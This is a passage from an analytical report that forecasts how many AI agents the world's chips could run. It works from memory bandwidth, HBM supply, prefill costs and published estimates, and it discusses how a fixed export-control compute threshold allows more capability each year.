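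*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario, also projected 100 million by the end of 2027, but started from production limits. Dean expected the output of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold per year, limited by memory and packaging, and the chips to become 1.35 times as efficient. Dean projected 18 million for the end of 2025, not far from what Epoch later found.

The long-run trend for bandwidth is modestly faster than the one for computing power. Bandwidth grows 4.1-fold a year, and Epoch used a rate of 3.4-fold for computing power in a May 2026 forecast. At these rates, bandwidth would grow about 1.75 times as much as computing power over three years. In that forecast, Epoch found that it made little difference which of the two limited inference, and settled on 3.4-fold annual growth in serving capacity.

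Newer evidence points to a larger gap. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reported in November that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A forecast of agent capacity based on computing power would have been 43% too low at the end of that year, and too low by a factor of more than five after three such years. The 4.6-fold estimate uses an index from Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. NVIDIA's 72-chip racks probably account for much of the difference, given how well they did in the agent benchmarks. However, the data cover only one year, when those racks were spreading quickly.

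Epoch does not appear to publish a matching series for memory capacity. The HBM chips in the earlier benchmark comparison have 24 to 36 GB of memory per TB/s of bandwidth, so a total bandwidth of 70 million TB/s implies roughly 1.7 to 2.5 billion GB of memory. Capacity may be growing slightly faster than bandwidth, since the B300 has more capacity than the B200 but no more bandwidth.

### From bandwidth to agents

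Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives enough detail to convert the bandwidth total into a number of agents. Its example is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters per token. At 4 bits per parameter, all the weights take up 500 GB, and the chips read 16 GB of them to generate one token for one user. With an 8-bit cache, each token of context adds about 35 KB, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context has a cache of 4.5 GB.

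The number of agents that the world's chips could keep writing is

agents = u × B / (r × b)

where B is the total bandwidth, u the fraction of it that chips achieve in practice, r the tokens per second each agent needs, and b the bytes the chips read per token. Epoch estimated u at 30% by fitting its model to 111 benchmark runs, and treats 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable. With those values and 70 million TB per second, the formula reduces to 600 million divided by b in GB.

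If the chips decode one request at a time, b is 16 + 4.5, or 20.5 GB, and the world could run about 29 million agents. Each would write quickly and then wait while others took their turns. If the chips decode in batches of 256, they read nearly all the experts at every step but spread the reading across 256 agents. Then b is 500/256 + 4.5, or about 6.5 GB, and the world could run 93 million agents.

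| Assumption changed | One request at a time | Batches of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 million | 93 million |
| Context of 8,000 tokens | 37 million | 269 million |
| Context of 256,000 tokens | 24 million | 55 million |
| Twice the active parameters, same total | 16 million | 93 million |
| Twice the active and total parameters | 16 million | 71 million |
| 15% of peak bandwidth achieved | 15 million | 46 million |
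| 60% of peak bandwidth achieved | 59 million | 186 million |

The number of active parameters, which developers usually advertise for such models, matters a great deal for single requests but hardly affects memory traffic in large batches, which depends on the total number of parameters. Context length matters mostly in large batches. At 128,000 tokens, even an unlimited batch would allow only 133 million agents, because every agent still needs its own cache.

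Not every chip could run batches of 256. An eight-chip H100 server would have 140 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 31 of these caches, so its operator would have to link several servers or accept smaller batches. But if agents waited for tools 60% of the time, as in TraceLab's recordings, about 230 million agents could be in progress at once, rather than 93 million. Their caches and the copies of the weights would need about 1.2 billion GB, within the rough total for memory capacity.

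### When reading the prompt takes over

The formula ignores prefill. Epoch's own model includes it, and assumes that operators overlap the two phases, using idle arithmetic units for one request's prefill while another request's decode waits for memory. For a rack of 72 GB200s serving B requests, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the time in milliseconds is

T = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

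The first term is arithmetic and the second is memory traffic. Memory limits the rack up to 869 requests, and arithmetic limits it beyond that. With 25,000 input tokens, the crossover drops to 130 requests.

Epoch applied the model to all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power. It found that with 8,000-token inputs, these chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second, enough for about 570 million users at 35 tokens per second each. Output would fall to 6 billion tokens per second (about 170 million users) with 25,000-token inputs, and to 500 million (about 14 million users) with 128,000-token inputs. Scaling the 14 million up to all the world's chips gives about 36 million users, well below the 93 million estimated from bandwidth alone.

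Prefill explains most of the difference. Epoch's model treats every request as new, so the chips process 128 input tokens for each output token. In TraceLab's coding sessions, servers reused most of the stored results and processed about 13 input tokens for each output token. Calculating roughly from the model's dimensions, this reuse cuts prefill arithmetic by about four-fifths, which makes memory bandwidth the limit again, though narrowly. Forecasts for agents should therefore follow bandwidth more closely than they would under Epoch's single-turn model, at least while operators have enough memory to keep caches. Li's later result points in the same direction.

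### Published estimates of the agent population

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion. The wide range comes mainly from the choice of model. Epoch thinks Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, so the 93 million above would also be lower for a leading closed model.

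*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) gives a much lower figure of 6.8 million "digital employees". It estimates that these could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, but that an agent operating ordinary desktop software is no faster than a person. Dean's estimate is a million copies, each working at 50 times human speed, on about 6% of one leading company's computing power in late 2027, assuming specialised inference chips and large gains in efficiency. The number of agents is a poor measure of how much work they could do unless their speed is also given.

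World totals also overstate how many chips are available for new uses, because companies need many of them for training and research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (range 1.3 to 2.2 million) and split its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and research. Half of those chips is about 6% of the world total and could run 5 million agents by the estimate above, if they used a model the size of Kimi K2.6. Most of that capacity was already serving paying customers.

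### HBM supply as an early signal

Shipments describe chips that already exist. Forecasters can look a little further ahead by tracking HBM, which a manufacturer needs at least eight weeks before a finished chip ships, according to Epoch AI. Processors enter production about 16 weeks before shipment, but they are a poor signal because AI uses so little of the supply. In 2025, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's advanced processor output, but more than 90% of its HBM by value and a similar share of the packaging capacity that joins HBM to processors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* reports that packaging became easier to obtain during the year while HBM became scarcer.

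Memory has also become a larger part of what a chip costs to make. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The size of the increase is uncertain, because the most extreme assumptions give ranges of 42 to 62% for early 2024 and 54 to 73% for late 2025. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

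Epoch measures HBM supply in dollars, using market estimates from the manufacturer Micron of $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Spending can rise because buyers get more memory or because memory costs more, and only more memory lets anyone run more agents. When HBM prices jumped in early 2026, a series measured in dollars would have shown growth even if factories had shipped no more memory than before.

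Stockpiling also weakens the signal from HBM supply. Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of the supply in the last quarter of 2024 to the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were buying ahead of the December export rule. Samsung alone sent an estimated 7 million stacks to China that December, for about $1.4 billion. At six stacks per chip, that would be enough for more than a million processors, although the price of about $200 per stack suggests an older, slower type. Stockpiled memory can go into working AI chips years later, while Epoch assumes a lag of eight weeks.

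The supply of HBM could also grow. TrendForce (2025) reports that one gigabyte of HBM takes as much factory capacity as four gigabytes of standard DRAM. It cites an estimate from the newspaper Commercial Times that, measured this way, AI would use nearly 20% of the world's DRAM output in 2026. If AI companies paid enough, memory makers could move more of the remaining capacity to HBM, leaving less for phones and computers.

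Analysts expect AI chips to increase in both number and memory per chip. Counterpoint Research's *HBM Demand for AI Server Compute ASICs to Grow 35x by 2028* (2026) forecasts that custom AI chips such as Google's will need 35 times as much HBM in 2028 as in 2024, with almost five times as much on each chip. The number of chips would rise only about sevenfold, so a forecast based on chip counts would miss most of the growth in memory.

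### One total, or a model for each type of chip

Adding up peak specifications assumes that different chips achieve similar fractions of their peaks. Epoch's model overestimated benchmark results fivefold on average before Epoch corrected it for real-world losses. Epoch based the correction on NVIDIA chips running one family of AI models, so it may not suit Google's or Huawei's chips.

New chip designs cause a different kind of error. The bandwidth series leaves out SRAM chips such as Groq's, but including their SRAM bandwidth would distort it more. The Cerebras wafers OpenAI has ordered would add about 630 million TB per second, nine times the total for the whole series, but very little memory capacity. The amount of useful work per operation may also differ between designs.

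Some AI governance researchers would therefore replace the single total with a separate forecast for each type of chip. Each forecast would track the limits on that type's design, its manufacture, and the software and networks around it once installed. The main limit might be factory output for wafer-sized chips and, for GPUs, how much of their peak performance operators can use. These researchers also expect AI tools to shorten chip design, which would break the trend from past GPU generations.

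The criticism of peak specifications is sound, but separate models would probably not change a 2027 forecast much. HBM chips still provide nearly all the world's capacity, and the newer types have too few public benchmarks to show how they perform with long contexts. Multiplying each chip's sales by its measured performance, as Li does, removes much of the error from using peak specifications and takes less guesswork than separate models. A 2030 forecast depends more on which designs succeed, so the case for separate models is stronger for that year.

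### Why a fixed threshold allows more each year

Chips permitted under a fixed limit, such as 12,000,000 TPP, can do more work over time. The number of tasks they complete per day is their daily token output divided by the tokens used per task. Better serving software raises daily token output, and better models reduce the tokens used per task.

For software, TechBriefly's *Nvidia reports 50x throughput gain for Blackwell Ultra in agentic AI push* (2026) reports that output per GPU with NVIDIA's serving program doubled at some user speeds between October 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would grow eightfold in a year, but engineers usually find the largest improvements soon after a chip's release, so output per GPU probably grows much more slowly for an older stock of chips.

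No comparable yearly rate seems to exist for tokens per task, though AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview suggest that the number is falling.

Prices reflect both effects, as well as changes in hardware costs and profit margins. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the task. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) gives a more cautious figure. It reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold per year. Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate, cited earlier, was 27-fold.

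Cheaper hardware explains some of this. Dean put the cost of owning an H100-equivalent at $40,000 in 2024 and $25,000 in 2025, a fall by a factor of 1.6. Dividing the gains by 1.6 leaves about 2-fold per year at the low end and 17-fold on Ruiloba Portilla's figure.

By the earlier estimate, the November 2026 threshold allows about 5,000 DeepSeek-V3 agents on 758 H200s. A year later, the same chips might do as much work, at the same quality, as 10,000 or even 85,000 of today's agents. To keep the amount of work allowed constant, the government would have to lower the threshold to about 370 H200s in the first case and 45 in the second. Changes in profit margins could account for part of either estimated increase, and gains on benchmarks may not carry over fully to hacking.

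The number of agents using the newest models may not rise. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2.6, and coding agents' contexts keep getting longer. A threshold can therefore become looser for an existing ability while staying as strict, or becoming stricter, for the newest one.
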